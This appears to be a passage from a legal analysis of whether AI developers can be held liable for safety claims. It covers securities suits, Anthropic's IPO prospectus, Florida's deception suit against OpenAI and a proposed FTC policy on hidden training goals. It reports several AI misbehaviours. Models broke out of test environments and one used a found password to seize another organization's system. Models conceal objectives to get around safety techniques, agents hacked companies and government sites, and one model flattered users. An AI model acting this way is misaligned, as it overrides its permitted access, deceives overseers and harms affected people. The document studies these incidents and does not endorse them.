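Of the 87 suits, 27 fall into both of the first two categories, so 77 concern revenue or exaggerated capability. Shah and colleagues at the consulting firm Secretariat used a narrower definition and counted 51 suits from 2020 through 2025. Neither count has a separate category for safety, so neither gives a total for safety suits. Shah and colleagues discuss at least four suits in which investors complained about physical safety: those against Tesla, General Motors, Evolv and TuSimple, a developer of self-driving trucks. Neither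 report gives an example of a suit over a claim that a language model is safe.

Defendants have done well so far. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of nine rulings between 2023 and mid-2025 in which judges dismissed each case at least in part. But a partial dismissal can let the most important claim proceed, and judges often let investors file a new complaint with more detail.

Eight of the suits in Secretariat's count had settled by January 2026, for a median of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions generally. The settlements ranged from $1.3 million to $189 million. TuSimple paid the largest, which made up more than 70 percent of the total. Its investors had alleged, among other things, that the company overstated its commitment to safety and hid problems with its trucks. One settlement isn't enough to show that safety cases settle for more,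 especially since this suit also involved TuSimple's alleged ties to a Chinese company. But there is no reason in these figures to think investor suits over safety are minor.

### Why going public raises the stakes

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement with the SEC. Most of it is the prospectus, the document investors read. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes the company liable to buyers if the registration statement contained a material misstatement when it took effect. The buyers don't have to prove intent or negligence, and in most cases they don't have to show that they read the document. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company has no such defense.

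Omissions are also riskier in a registration statement. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements. But Section 11 expressly covers a failure to state facts that the SEC's rules require, and those rules call for a discussion of the investment's main risks.

Because the safe harbor excludes initial offerings, a company going public has to rely on an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution". Under this doctrine, specific warnings next to a forecast can make the forecast immaterial. The doctrine works much like the first part of the safe harbor but lacks the second, which protects a company unless investors prove that it knew the forecast was false.

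Section 11 claims appeared in 22 of the 87 suits in CRA's count. In 2024 they appeared in 22 percent of AI-related suits, compared with 11 percent of all securities class actions. CRA suggests this may be because companies with AI products account for many recent offerings.

Section 11 also limits what buyers can recover. Damages start from the price a buyer paid, up to the offering price, and the company can reduce them by proving that something other than the misstatement caused the loss. Buyers must also trace their shares to the registration statement, which is fairly easy soon after an offering but can become almost impossible once employees and early investors start selling their own shares.

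Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold 980 million shares at $83 each and began trading on November 19, 2026, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Suppose a court later found a material misstatement in its prospectus, and the shares were worth $60 when investors sued. A buyer who still held them could claim up to $23 a share under Section 11. Someone who bought at the first trade's price of $111.50 would have lost $51.50 a share, but could also claim no more than $23. If every share in the offering qualified, the maximum total would be about $22.5 billion. If the shares were worth more than $83 at the time of the suit, buyers who still held them would have no Section 11 damages.

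### What Anthropic told investors about safety

On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its legal structure as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a letter to investors in which the founders call the company "a deeply values-driven organization". Anthropic also writes that it believes frontier AI companies "must invest in safety and alignment".

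None of these passages says that Claude is safe. A court would probably treat the commitment and the values as puffery, as the New York court treated Cigna's code of ethics. The sentence about what AI companies must do is an opinion about the industry. Anthropic's investors would have one argument that Cigna's did not, because the company, according to Ortutay, seeks business customers by emphasizing safety. As in Massey's case, a judge might take general assurances more seriously from a company that makes safety part of its sales pitch.

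Anthropic was much more specific about what could go wrong. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that misaligned systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. Its models already write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and it warned that misbehavior in this work could introduce vulnerabilities into future models. It also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Given these disclosures, investors would find it hard to argue that Anthropic had promised them an aligned model.

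The prospectus also describes incidents that had already happened. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that four models broke out of their testing environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A mistake during cybersecurity testing with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. An early version of one model found a stored password, used it to take administrator control of another organization's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight or coordinate with one another.

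Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed training its next main model for more than a month while it improved its protections against theft. In October 2026, the FTC had sent the company a civil investigative demand (a compulsory request for information) covering consumer protection, privacy and product safety.

These statements of fact create more legal risk than the talk of values because someone could check them. For example, "We found no evidence" would be false if Anthropic's staff had found such evidence. If they had barely looked, it could be misleading under the reasoning in *Omnicare*, since a reader would assume a serious investigation. There is no sign that either happened.

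Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, argues in a detailed commentary, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company's prospectus plays down the danger of AI. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment problems mostly as routine. Senior people at the company have been blunter elsewhere. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he said the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

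An investor would struggle to win a claim that the prospectus should have included these estimates. Both men had stated them publicly, so a court could conclude that repeating them would have given investors little new information. *Omnicare* also doesn't require a company to publish every opinion its staff hold.

Investors who wanted to challenge the "strongest safeguards" claim in City AM's headline would generally need to use Rule 10b-5 and prove scienter, because Section 11 covers the registration statement and not remarks made elsewhere. They would also have to show that "strongest" was more than a boast.

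### Do long warnings protect a company?

Anthropic's warnings are unusually long, at about 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's offering (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Companies write such sections partly to protect themselves. Specific warnings support the "bespeaks caution" defense and make it harder for a buyer to claim surprise. For example, a buyer who read about the four models could not easily say that Anthropic had hidden the possibility of an escape.

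But warnings about the future can't correct a false statement about the present, and they can themselves mislead. In 2017 Facebook told investors that people could improperly gain access to its users' data. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained such data. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that investors could sue because Facebook had described something as hypothetical when it had already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, but in November 2024 it dismissed the case without ruling.

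Not all courts accept this reasoning. Yum! Brands, which owns KFC, had warned that food-safety problems could hurt its business. Investors claimed that the company already knew of tests showing drug residues in chicken from its Chinese suppliers. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati ruled for the company, reasoning that readers understand a risk factor as a warning about the future, not a report on current conditions.

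The Ninth Circuit's view seems more persuasive when a company knows that a serious event has already happened. An investor who reads that something "could" happen will usually assume that it hasn't happened yet, at least on a scale that matters. The Sixth Circuit's concern is stronger for minor problems. A restaurant chain always has some food-safety complaints, and a developer's models produce some harmful answers every day. If each of these made the word "could" misleading, companies would have to list trivial incidents in their filings. Courts can avoid that by asking whether the event was material.

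Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so a federal suit over its prospectus would probably fall under the Ninth Circuit's rule. The company reported the four escapes as past events, which avoided the mistake that Facebook allegedly made. Ortutay quotes a more conditional passage, in which Anthropic says it would suffer if its "guardrails or safeguards fail to prevent such misuse". If people had already caused serious harm by getting past Claude's safeguards, a court would check whether the prospectus disclosed that elsewhere.

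A week after its first filing, Anthropic added another conditional statement. Its amendment of November 2 said that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" and that reaching it would trigger extra safety requirements. The update shows that Anthropic revised a warning as its expectations changed, which should help it in court. But under Section 11, courts judge a registration statement as of the day it takes effect. If the company had already met the threshold by then and the final text still said "may", investors could make the same argument they made against Facebook.

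As of early December 2026, no shareholders appear to have sued over the prospectus. Under Section 11, buyers must sue within one year of when they discovered a misstatement, or should have discovered it, and no more than three years after the offering.

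## Can a state sue an AI developer for calling its chatbot safe?

On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. According to *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (Mealey's, 2026), the complaint opens with a screenshot from ChatGPT's website that says the product was "built with safety in mind". Florida responds "Not so" in the first numbered paragraph.

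The state makes ten claims, including several for negligence and defective design. Its main deception claim, Count III, relies on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a general consumer statute not written with AI in mind. The act's test for deception is close to the FTC's, and the legislature told Florida courts to give "great weight" to how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5.

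Florida can ask for more than the FTC could. The act allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known its conduct was deceptive. The state can seek penalties even for a careless first offense. Florida does not explain in its complaint how to count violations, but it says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, and a thousand violations could cost OpenAI $10 million.

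But the act does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, and much of the complaint is about suicides and shootings. In Count III, the state could use those events only as evidence that OpenAI's statements were misleading. It would have to seek compensation for the injuries under its other claims.

Paragraph 209 lists the alleged deceptions. Florida says OpenAI and Altman:

- falsely assured the public that ChatGPT is safe;
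- falsely claimed that it can carry out complex tasks;
- falsely presented it as having human characteristics;
- falsely claimed that it goes through adequate safety testing;
- failed to warn of its dangers.

The first four all begin with the word "falsely". A Florida court could follow the FTC's substantiation rule, but the state does not argue in Count III that OpenAI lacked evidence for its claims. The state therefore has the harder job of proving them false.

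### Did OpenAI say that ChatGPT was safe?

Paragraph 209 describes only one assurance in any detail, OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission". Florida alleges that the company said this while knowing that ChatGPT often gives false or dangerous information. OpenAI provided some of the evidence of that knowledge when it acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might respond to unsafe input with advice on committing crimes.

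Evidence about OpenAI's priorities would contradict its mission statement more directly than evidence about ChatGPT's answers, because a company can make safety central to its mission and still release a product that gives unsafe answers. Jan Leike, who led a team working on long-term AI safety, told the board that the company put products and revenue first, and alignment and safety third. He left in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The state may still lose on this claim, because the mission statement closely resembles the code of ethics that the court in Cigna's case dismissed as puffery.

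"Built with safety in mind" has slightly more content. It implies that OpenAI considered safety when it designed the product, and it would be false if nobody had. Florida instead alleges that managers overruled safety staff who raised concerns. The state's better argument is that the phrase appeared on a page for parents, and a parent deciding whether to let a 14-year-old use ChatGPT might reasonably take it to mean that the product is safe for a child that age.

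Florida's strongest example is a post on OpenAI's LinkedIn account: "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The words "by default" describe how the product works before anyone changes a setting, and the state alleges several facts about that:

- The free version does not check users' ages.
- The paid version asks for an age but does not verify it.
- Parents have been able to link their account to a child's since September 2025, but OpenAI does not require it.
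- Parents who do link accounts receive alerts only in "limited situations" and cannot ask to see what their child has told ChatGPT.

If a 14-year-old can use ChatGPT without giving a true age, OpenAI may not know to apply its teen settings. That would contradict "by default" more directly than any single harmful conversation. OpenAI has a partial answer. In January 2026 it announced that it had begun estimating users' ages from their behavior and applying teen protections to accounts that seemed to belong to minors. The claim would then depend on how often the estimates are right. OpenAI could also point to the word "helps", since a safeguard can help keep teenagers safe even if some are still harmed.

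Much of the state's evidence about harm to teenagers concerns older versions of the product. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, was using GPT-4o. Florida's lawyers viewed the LinkedIn post on June 1, 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. To prove that the post was false, they need evidence about the version teenagers were using when OpenAI published it.

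A 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, is closer to what the state needs. Its researchers posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then produced detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. The state could repeat this test on a current model with the default teen settings. The state also cites a psychiatrist's finding that, 90 percent of the time, chatbots backed a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her room for a month, but that figure covers a group of chatbots, not ChatGPT alone.

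Florida also uses the LinkedIn post in Count IX, a fraudulent misrepresentation claim against OpenAI but not Altman. In that count, the state alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. "Should have known" is enough for a civil penalty under the consumer statute but usually not for fraud, which generally requires that the speaker knew the statement was false and that people relied on it.

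### Is ChatGPT as capable as the advertisements suggest?

One OpenAI campaign shows ChatGPT helping a family run a 2,000-acre farm by recording harvests, mapping plantings and diagnosing crop problems. Another shows it writing code, setting prices and dealing with staff for a family tamale business. Altman promoted GPT-5 in August 2025 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

Florida's evidence against these claims is broad but seldom concerns the tasks in the advertisements. The state cites an international study in which AI assistants, including ChatGPT, misrepresented the news in about 45 percent of their answers. It describes how courts fined lawyers between $1,000 and $10,000 after they relied on cases ChatGPT had invented. It also mentions bad tax advice and a review of 47,000 conversations that turned up conspiracy theories. These failures are real, but they do not show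 that ChatGPT is bad at an advertised task such as keeping harvest records.

OpenAI also claimed that an agent version of ChatGPT significantly outperformed people on realistic data science tasks. This is the most testable of the capability claims, but Florida offers no evidence about data science. Altman's line about experts is harder to classify. "In your pocket" is a figure of speech, but "Ph.D. level" suggests a measurable standard, and the FTC objected when DoNotPay made a similar comparison to lawyers.

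The state's evidence bears most directly on OpenAI's claims about health. OpenAI's social media posts encouraged people to use ChatGPT to help manage their medical care. The state cites a 2026 study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, and says it shows that AI misdiagnosed people as often as they misdiagnosed themselves. But when the researchers gave the medical scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. Members of the public who discussed the same scenarios with the models did so less than 35 percent of the time, which was no better than people working without them. Much of the problem was that people left out details or did not take up the right suggestion when talking with the models.

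This may still help Florida. An advertisement aimed at ordinary people implies that they will benefit, and a model that does well only when a researcher types in the full case doesn't support that claim. But Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o among other models, so the study has the same problem with dates as the evidence about teenagers.

Florida also objects that the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. OpenAI does disclose this in a short notice under the chat window. As with Listerine's label, a court would have to decide whether the notice changes the message people took from the advertisements.

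### What did OpenAI say about its testing?

The state's allegations about testing are its most detailed. In early 2024, OpenAI learned that Google planned to release a new model that spring and moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before Google's release. Florida alleges that the company then tested GPT-4o for one week when it needed months, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI's preparedness team, which checks models for catastrophic risks, later admitted that the process had been "squeezed".

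The complaint lacks a clear statement that these facts contradict. Florida quotes no advertisement that told consumers ChatGPT had passed adequate tests. The nearest thing it mentions is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a published set of rules that, according to the state, required high-risk systems to undergo extensive evaluation by highly qualified experts and outside auditors. If OpenAI told the public that it followed those rules and did not follow them for GPT-4o, Florida would have a strong process claim. It would need to show that GPT-4o counted as high-risk under the framework, which step OpenAI skipped, and that the framework mattered to people choosing a chatbot.

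Otherwise the state has to argue that OpenAI implied the tests were adequate whenever it described ChatGPT as safe. That argument is plausible, since few people would expect a company to call a product safe after rushing its safety tests. But "adequate" is a matter of judgment, and a court may want a consumer survey before accepting that people took that message from a LinkedIn post.

The complaint does allege some specific false statements about safety reviews. Florida alleges that Altman told OpenAI's board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4. The board allegedly asked for proof and found that the panel had not approved some of them. Florida also alleges that in 2023 Altman told a colleague that the company's lawyers had said a new model did not need a safety review, which surprised OpenAI's general counsel. These statements are easy to check and could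 help show that Altman knew about gaps in testing, but they did not mislead consumers, who never heard them.

### What should OpenAI have warned people about?

Florida says OpenAI should have warned people about risks that include self-harm, violence, addiction and cognitive decline. To win this claim, the state has to connect OpenAI's silence to a false belief that the company created. The phrase "Helps keep teens safe by default" makes that connection easier to show, because a parent who reads it would probably want to know that the protections may not apply to a child who gives a false age.

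OpenAI did publish some of its models' faults. The GPT-4 report acknowledged that the model could give advice on committing crimes, and in April 2025 the company admitted that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida treats these admissions as proof that OpenAI knew about the faults. OpenAI could answer that it disclosed them, though few parents read technical reports.

The evidence is weaker for some of the other risks. For loneliness, Florida cites a four-week study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialized less. People chose how much time to spend, so the result may arise partly because lonely people use chatbots more. For cognitive decline, Florida cites a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with and without AI. People usually concentrate less on a task when they have help, which does not establish lasting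 damage. A company is unlikely to deceive anyone by leaving out a risk that researchers have not yet established, unless it claims that the risk does not exist.

### The pledge of computing power

Florida alleges that Altman promised 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on AI alignment, but that the team received 1 to 2 percent. A researcher on the team said most of that was on the company's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The team studied how to stop a very capable AI from appearing helpful and then turning against people.

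Florida cites an April 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for both the promise and the shortfall, and it has not produced OpenAI's own records. Much of the complaint's account of life inside the company also relies on press reporting. Florida makes its allegations about OpenAI's public statements on personal knowledge and all others "upon information and belief", which is normal at this stage but would not be enough at trial. OpenAI's records of who used which chips could settle the factual question.

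The wording of the promise also matters. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. The complaint dates Altman's pledge to 2022 and leaves out both "to date" and the four-year period.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power when it promised the team 20 of them, and 200 units when it dissolved the team about ten months later. If the team should have had all 20 units by then, it was due 10 percent of the company's total, at least five times the share Florida alleges it got. But if OpenAI planned to build up to 20 units evenly over four years, the team was due only about 4 units by then, or 2 percent of the total. The alleged share would then be at or slightly below what OpenAI had promised.

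Most people who heard the announcement probably expected the team to get a large share of the company's computers fairly soon. If Florida can prove that the team got less, it could argue that reasonable readers would have expected the same and that OpenAI is responsible for the ambiguity. Florida would probably also have to show that OpenAI did not intend to keep the promise when making it, because a company can sincerely make a promise and later change its mind.

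Even then, the pledge fits poorly into a consumer case. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework is unlikely to care how many chips OpenAI gives to alignment researchers. The pledge would have mattered more to scientists deciding whether to work there, to lawmakers and perhaps to investors. Paragraph 209 does not mention the pledge. Florida discusses it in a part of the complaint about Altman's management and brings it into Count III only by repeating all its earlier allegations.

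### OpenAI's response

OpenAI has said little in public about the deception claims. After Florida asked for an injunction in September, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that people want to know AI is being developed safely, and that this "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". He added that OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, not one company (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

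OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment in a related case. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing the company in federal court because the gunman used ChatGPT beforehand. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has argued against this defense. In May 2025, at an early stage of a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, another federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

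The First Amendment would be a weaker defense against most of Count III, because the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial advertising. "Helps keep teens safe by default" is OpenAI's own advertising, whatever a court decides about chatbot output. The defense is more relevant to Florida's allegation that ChatGPT misrepresents itself as human by saying "I" and using emotional language, because that allegation treats the product's output as the deceptive statement. OpenAI could also argue that reasonable people know they are using a computer program, although Florida says some young users may believe the program is conscious.

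### From state court to federal court and back

OpenAI first tried to move the case from state to federal court, which a defendant can do if the case raises a federal claim. By mid-July the case was before Judge Aileen Cannon in the federal court in Fort Pierce, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The dispute over the move was about Count IV, in which Florida alleges that OpenAI violated the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act by collecting data from children under 13.

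Florida had tried to keep the case out of federal court by writing in its complaint that it was making no federal claims and cited federal statutes only to show what state law forbids. It told the federal court that many of its allegations, including those about safety warnings, testing and reliability, had nothing to do with children's privacy. The state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

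In September the federal court sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) gives two reasons. A state consumer claim does not become a federal case just because it relies on a violation of federal law, and "complete preemption" did not apply. Under that rare doctrine, a federal statute governs a subject so thoroughly that courts treat any state claim about it as federal.

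The ruling did not address whether OpenAI deceived anyone. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides Florida's claim about children's data. But a state judge will now interpret the state's consumer statute, and Florida has asked for a jury. Other attorneys general who want to avoid federal court could write their complaints the same way.

### What would the September motion forbid?

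On September 28, 2026, Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI while the case continues. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from:

- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy;
- developing new models without independent safety guardrails;
- letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT;
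- collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
- prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

The motion also targets ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person.

The first of these requests, an order against misrepresentation, is the only one that deals directly with safety claims. It is narrower than Uthmeier's demand in a video that day that OpenAI "stop calling it safe", because the company could still make true statements about safety. But OpenAI would not know whether it could keep publishing "helps keep teens safe by default" until the court decided whether that sentence is false. Florida's procedural rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, so a judge who agreed with the state would probably have to identify particular claims. The judge could instead follow the DoNotPay order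 and allow safety claims for which OpenAI already has competent and reliable evidence.

Most of the new evidence in the motion concerns the behavior of OpenAI's agents. It includes the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government health site. The state also cites reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behavior. According to Walker and Lotz, most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

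These incidents give more support to the request about developing new models than to the request about misrepresentation. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall, who subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in August, described the system responsible as an experimental model (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). A parent who reads that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe is thinking about what it will tell a teenager, not whether an unreleased model might break into another company's network. The incidents would contradict a statement that OpenAI keeps all its systems under control, but Florida's original complaint does not quote such a statement.

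Florida also tries to use OpenAI's own calls for regulation against it. The motion describes the injunction as one that the defendants "have publicly endorsed", and Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he "meant what he said about slowing down". OpenAI had recently paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. But a company can favor rules that bind every developer and still oppose an order that binds only itself, which was the point of Pusateri's reply.

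A party seeking a temporary injunction in Florida normally has to show, among other things, a substantial likelihood of winning. A ruling on the request about misrepresentation could therefore be the first indication of how a judge sees the deception claims. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

### Other states' cases

Other states sued over chatbot safety before Florida did. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot, and accused the company of misleading families about how safe the app was. Kentucky also relied on consumer protection law when it sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, in January 2026. It alleged that the company had exposed children to sexual content and encouragement to harm themselves. Texas settled with Pieces Technologies without filing a lawsuit, in a dispute over a much narrower claim, a published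 error rate.

Snapchat and Character.AI have far narrower uses than ChatGPT and are especially popular with young people, so a state can more easily say what "safe" would have meant to their audience. OpenAI sells the same product to farmers, programmers and teenagers, and an assurance that is reasonable for a farmer may mislead a teenager. Florida handles this problem best when it focuses on statements OpenAI addressed to parents.

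New Mexico has taken a similar claim further than any other state, in its case against Meta over Facebook and Instagram. The state accused Meta of telling the public that its apps were safe for young people while its staff knew of widespread sexual exploitation and other harm. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and set civil penalties of $375 million. The jurors could compare Meta's public statements with its internal messages and research. Florida has mostly newspaper and magazine accounts of what OpenAI's staff knew, so its case may depend on the documents it can obtain before trial.

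No court has yet issued a leading decision on whether an assurance about a chatbot's safety is puffery. OpenAI would have a good chance of persuading a court that "core to our mission" is puffery. It would have a much smaller chance with "safe by default", because that phrase describes how the product's settings work, and a court could test it by opening a new account.

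## Could the FTC treat the way a model is trained as deception?

Florida's case is mainly about how ChatGPT behaves and what OpenAI has said about it. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would also apply deception law to the goals a developer trains its model to pursue. If a company advertised its model as giving the best possible answers but secretly trained it to serve another purpose, the FTC would consider the company likely to be deceiving its users.

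The proposal came from Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The order promotes a single national policy on AI in place of different rules in each state. According to the FTC, it directed the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The agency had 90 days to do this, as Tech Policy Press reported, and missed the deadline by more than three months.

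The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comment on a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The public had until July 31 to respond. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed.

### The FTC's argument, step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. AI companies claim, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the "best output possible given technological and resource constraints".
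2. Reasonable consumers therefore expect truthful and accurate answers that serve the goals they have set.
3. A company that steers its system toward a different goal is likely to mislead them, unless it adequately discloses what it is doing.
4. The hidden goal is material, because it would affect what consumers choose or do.

The FTC supports the first step by quoting marketing from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including the phrases "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion". It supports the second with a news report that people accept AI answers unchecked more than 90 percent of the time. Both details appear in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026). Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, supports some parts of the proposal and criticizes others.

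The company's motive for steering a model makes no difference. According to Reed Smith (2026), the FTC mentions making a profit, shaping public opinion and complying with state law as possible motives.

If a company advertises that its travel chatbot finds the best hotel for each customer, but trains it to favor hotels that pay a commission, the company has misled customers about how the chatbot chooses. This is true even if every hotel it recommends is clean and reasonably priced and the chatbot never says anything false. Applying the theory here would be close to existing law, since the FTC has long treated hidden paid endorsements as deceptive.

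The FTC's main example, which is political and much less familiar, is that a company might train a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the company considers "historical injustices". Sayyed points out that the FTC's main evidence that companies do this is a single news story about an Anthropic employee's remarks. He argues that because the FTC requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims, it should hold its own policy to a similar standard.

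### Hallucinations and disclosure

The FTC does not treat ordinary mistakes as steering. Hallucinations caused by technological limits do not by themselves violate Section 5, but Arnold & Porter (2026) note that a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often they happen. Texas accused Pieces Technologies of such a misrepresentation.

The exception depends on why an answer is wrong. A chatbot might give the wrong death toll for a war because its training data were poor or because its developer trained it to make one side look better. The user sees the same false number either way, but only the second case would support a charge of steering. The FTC would therefore need evidence about how the developer built the chatbot, as well as examples of its mistakes.

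A company can also avoid the problem by telling users about the other goal. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) explains that neither a passage in the terms of service nor a single notice in fine print would be enough. The further a practice departs from what users expect, the more prominent the disclosure has to be.

The travel company could probably meet this standard with a one-line notice next to its results that it favors hotels that pay. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to describe because its developer may train it to be polite and brief, avoid copying books, protect children and stay out of political arguments. Few people would read a notice listing all these goals. The FTC accepts that AI systems usually pursue several objectives and that consumers often expect this. But it does not give a clear test for which ones a company must disclose, and it concedes in a footnote that the exact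 line for bias "may be difficult to draw".

### Why this matters for alignment claims

In its earlier AI cases, the FTC mostly compared a company's claims with what its product did. Under the new theory, a company whose model performed well on every test could still deceive people by misrepresenting the model's objective, which is what an alignment claim is about.

Because good answers can't show which goal a model is pursuing, the theory also suggests checking such claims against the developer's records, which can show which goal the developer trained the model for. These records include the scoring rules it used in training, the guidance it gave to people who rated answers, and any hidden instructions it adds to users' conversations. The FTC can demand this material before it decides whether to sue.

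Such records are better evidence of what the developer intended than of what the model learned. A developer that wants truthful answers might reward the ones its raters mark as true. The model may then learn to produce answers that sound convincing to raters, including some false ones. The developer didn't choose that result, so the FTC would probably have to treat it as a technological limit. But if the developer had advertised that the model always tells the truth, the FTC could still challenge that claim as false or unsupported.

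The same distinction applies to flattery. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Flattery that training produces by accident resembles a hallucination. The case looks much more like the travel chatbot if a developer deliberately trains a model to flatter people so that they keep paying, and advertises its advice as honest.

Some developers publish the goals they train for. The American Civil Liberties Union's comment *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec, which directs ChatGPT to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and not to help extremists promote violence. Publishing such a document lets users learn what the company is aiming for and gives the FTC a specific claim to compare with the company's training records. But most people who use a chatbot never read its specification, so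 the FTC might not accept it as adequate disclosure.

### Would safety training count as steering?

Developers train models to refuse some requests and answer others cautiously. When a model refuses a request, the user does not get what they asked for, so the theory could in principle apply to safety training.

The FTC has addressed only part of this issue. It says reasonable consumers would not expect a system to produce content that is "clearly and unequivocally not protected by the First Amendment", and it exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity.

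But many answers that developers train models to withhold would be lawful. A pharmacology textbook can state the lethal dose of a medicine, while a developer may train its chatbot not to give that number to someone who seems suicidal. The FTC neither calls such training deceptive nor specifically exempts it. It does accept that AI systems pursue several objectives, and this would probably cover most safety training, because few people expect a chatbot to help them hurt themselves.

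Sayyed warns that safety training could be at risk. He reasons that an undisclosed safety refusal diverts a user from her objective just as an undisclosed aim of promoting equity does. He thinks the FTC should require disclosure of both or neither, unless it has evidence that consumers expect one and not the other. He wants the final version to state that safety training is lawful and that refusals following a company's disclosed policies are too.

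His comparison works less well when the refusal is obvious. If a chatbot replies that it can't help with a request, the user knows she has not received an answer and can look elsewhere. A hidden restriction is more likely to mislead. Suppose a developer trains a model to leave important steps out of its answers about dangerous chemicals while presenting those answers as complete. A chemist with a legitimate purpose might rely on one without knowing that it was incomplete. The developer may have a good reason for the restriction, but motive is no defense under the FTC's approach. The developer could reduce its legal risk by saying publicly that the model withholds some details on dangerous subjects, without listing them.

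### Do people expect only accuracy?

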